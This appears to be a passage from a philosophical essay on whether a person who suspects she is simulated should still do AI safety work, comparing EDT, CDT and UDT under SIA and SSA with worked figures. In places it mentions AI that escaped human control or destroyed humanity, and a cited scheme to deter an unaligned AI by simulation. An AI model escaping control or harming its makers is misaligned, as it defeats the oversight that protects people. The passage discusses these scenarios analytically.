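A follower of EDT who is convinced that the original's descendants are simulating her already believes that the original civilization survived. She assigns its survival a probability of 1 whether or not she does safety work, so the work is worth 100,000 × (1 − 1) = 0 units. If she neglects safety work, she may conclude that her original chose differently or that other people saved the original civilization, but she will never conclude that it died.

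The two theories disagree about whether to count civilizations that left no simulated people behind. In a comment on *Can you control the past*, Vladimir Nesov points out that an agent's policy determines which instances of the agent exist as well as how they act. Here the policy of neglecting safety work means 99,900 fewer copies. None of the remaining copies can observe this loss, but a follower of UDT counts the extinctions that caused it.

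The UDT figure assumes that the copy has no evidence the original lacked. If the copy relies on Bostrom's argument, for example, the original could have found it just as convincing. A policy of abandoning safety work because of that argument would have led the original to abandon the work too, when survival was still uncertain.

For the same reason, a copy who relies on such evidence should not be completely sure that she is a copy. One person was in her position if the original civilization died out, and 1,000 were if it survived. Suppose she uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), which gives more weight to worlds with more people in her position. Her probability that the original civilization survives is then about 99.93 percent with safety work and 99.90 percent without it. That difference is worth about 33 units, while near-term help is worth about 999, because nearly 1,000 people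 probably give it with her.

That result comes from combining EDT with SIA. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), if the reference class contains only the original and her copies, having more copies doesn't make survival more probable. A follower of EDT who uses SSA and can't tell which copy she is still counts 10,000 units for safety work and about 500 for near-term help. A follower of CDT who uses SIA puts her chance of being the original at between 1 in 600 and 1 in 500, so she values safety work at 17 to 20 units and near-term help at 1. The objection is most damaging to people who treat their choices as evidence and also take their existence as evidence for a world full of copies.

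### What a copy still doesn't know

Survival is only part of what safety work might achieve. A civilization can survive with cruel institutions, or with AI systems that serve only a few people. If safety work would make a surviving future 2 percent better on average, it would be worth 2,000 units to a follower of EDT with exact copies, even if she were certain of survival. Near-term help by all 1,000 people would be worth 1,000 units.

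But the simulation may also contain evidence about how good that future is. *Our Reality* says that many people would think it wrong to create conscious beings who suffer without knowing they are in a simulation. If the original's descendants have done this, they may not be as kind as the original hoped. That conclusion is less certain than the original's survival, because the descendants might be good in most respects and consider the research worth the suffering, or the people who seem to suffer most might not be conscious.

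The fate of other original civilizations may be open too. Suppose the universe contains 1,000 civilizations like the ones above, and their inhabitants all reason alike. A copy who knows that her own original's civilization survived still doesn't know what happened to the other 999. She expects 599.4 of them to survive if she does safety work and 499.5 if she doesn't. The difference is worth almost 10 million units, while near-term help by everyone is worth roughly 500,000. So in a large universe, the objection removes only a thousandth of the evidential value of safety work, provided that her choice correlates as closely with the other originals' choices as with her own original's. If she resembles only her own original, the fate of the other civilizations gives her no reason to do safety work.

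### If everyone who suspects a simulation stops

The objection might also undermine itself. If people give up safety work whenever they suspect they are simulated, and people in the original civilizations think the same way, more of those civilizations will fail. That leaves fewer descendants to run simulations, and so less reason for anyone to suspect they are simulated. As Greene explains, one way to approach the simulation argument is to consider what technology our civilization is likely to develop and whether we would use it to simulate our history. Someone who expects us to die out before then has much less reason to think our descendants are simulating her.

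How much this matters depends on how far survival falls. In the example, a fall from 60 to 50 percent lowers the average number of copies per original from about 599 to about 500. The chance of being simulated barely changes, from 99.83 to 99.80 percent, and would drop to one half only if survival fell to about one civilization in a thousand. The reason for stopping weakens somewhat faster, because near-term help is worth a sixth less when a sixth fewer copies give it. But this effect is small unless survival depends mostly on safety work.

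The person who started an online discussion of the extreme case suggested that choosing to work for the long future is a sign of being simulated, because people who make that choice go on to create simulations. He also suggested that choosing pleasure is a sign of being unsimulated, because a civilization that chooses pleasure never creates them. He compared this to Newcomb's problem and asked which choice was the causal one and which the evidential one.

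A commenter replied that, on these assumptions, the problem is not Newcomb-like and CDT and EDT would agree. If humanity survives only when people act for the long term, and simulations exist only when humanity survives, nobody can both live for pleasure and be in a simulation. A person about to abandon the future should therefore conclude that she is the original and that her choice will destroy that future. The commenter thought the right decision would depend on the number of simulations and on how much that choice affects the future.

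The commenter reached this agreement by assuming that each person controls her policy, and the agreement can fail without that assumption. Suppose survival is worth 100,000 units and depends entirely on the choice between safety work and near-term help, and a surviving civilization runs a million copies. A follower of EDT does safety work, because she compares a world worth 100,000 units with one in which a single person gives near-term help and then everyone dies. A follower of CDT who expects to do safety work thinks she is almost certainly a copy, so the work is worth about 0.1 units to her and near-term help is better. But if she expects to give near-term help, she must be the original, and safety work is worth 100,000 units. Whichever she expects to choose, the other option looks better. With 999 copies, safety work is better in both cases, because it is worth about 100 units to her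 even if she expects to do it.

The person who started the discussion also wondered whether every species clever enough to reach space would decide it was simulated and give up, though he admitted this was an extreme claim. If it were true, no civilization would run simulations, so all of those species would have given up because they wrongly believed they were simulated.

### Simulators who are not our descendants

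The same commenter rejected the assumption that simulations of us exist only if humanity survives. An AI that humans built and failed to control might have its own reasons to simulate the twenty-first century, and alien civilizations might run simulations to learn about other civilizations. Another participant suggested that an AI that had destroyed or enslaved humanity might study how humans could have stopped it, to prepare for similar species elsewhere. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik also notes that other civilizations could simulate us while studying the origin of life on various planets, even if nobody descended from Earth ever does.

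The simulators could even be a luckier species than the one they simulate. *You can in fact bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* discusses a plan for a civilization that has succeeded in making AI safe. The civilization would simulate many young species building advanced AI, enough that a real AI that had escaped control would suspect it was in one of these simulations and spare its makers as a precaution. A simulated species may therefore have failed to make AI safe even though its simulators survived.

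Being simulated can also be evidence of failure. According to *Our Reality*, an AI studying possible rivals would simulate reckless species more often than sensible ones. Few possible AI systems share their makers' values, so the AI doing the simulating would need fewer simulations to sample them adequately.

If a woman knew that she was being simulated by the AI that destroyed the original civilization, safety work would again be worth nothing under EDT, this time because the original had certainly failed. The evidential argument has force only if she is unsure who is simulating her. The next table shows how much. It assumes 1,000 people in her position if the original civilization survived, and varies the number if it failed. It also assumes that everyone chooses alike, and the EDT columns assume SIA.

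| People in her position if the original failed | Safety work (EDT) | Near-term help (EDT) | Safety work (UDT) | Near-term help (UDT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 999 | 10,000 | 500.5 |
| 10 | 328 | 990 | 10,000 | 505 |
| 100 | 2,841 | 918 | 10,000 | 550 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,953 | 9,182 | 10,000 | 5,500 |

Under EDT, safety work becomes better than near-term help once a failed civilization has about 31 people in her position. It recovers its full value when success and failure lead to equal numbers of people in her position, because being in that position is then no evidence about whether the civilization survives. If failed civilizations are simulated far more than successful ones, near-term help is better again. A follower of UDT prefers safety work in every row.

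Tomasik's model assumes that simulations of humans make up the same share of all simulations as human civilizations do of all civilizations. He notes that this could be true if every civilization simulates all the others in proportion to their numbers, or if only human descendants simulate humans. His comparison comes out the same either way, but a simulated person's original civilization may well have failed in the first case, whereas it must have survived in the second.

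Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. One participant in another online discussion thought that most simulations of us come from neighbouring civilizations trying to predict the aliens they will meet, because ancestor simulations require a very good outcome, which seems rare. But *Our Reality* also lists reasons why an AI might never run simulations of this kind. Advanced AI systems might be able to predict one another using game theory alone, estimating what evolved species build might take fewer resources than simulating them, or intelligent life might be so rare that rivals never meet.

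Relying more heavily on alien simulators also leaves less reason to think that anyone is simulating us at all. We can at least guess that our descendants would be curious about their own past, but we know much less about what aliens would want to simulate. If we are probably not simulated, the original civilization's survival is probably still undecided, and the causal case for safety work is strong without the argument from correlation.
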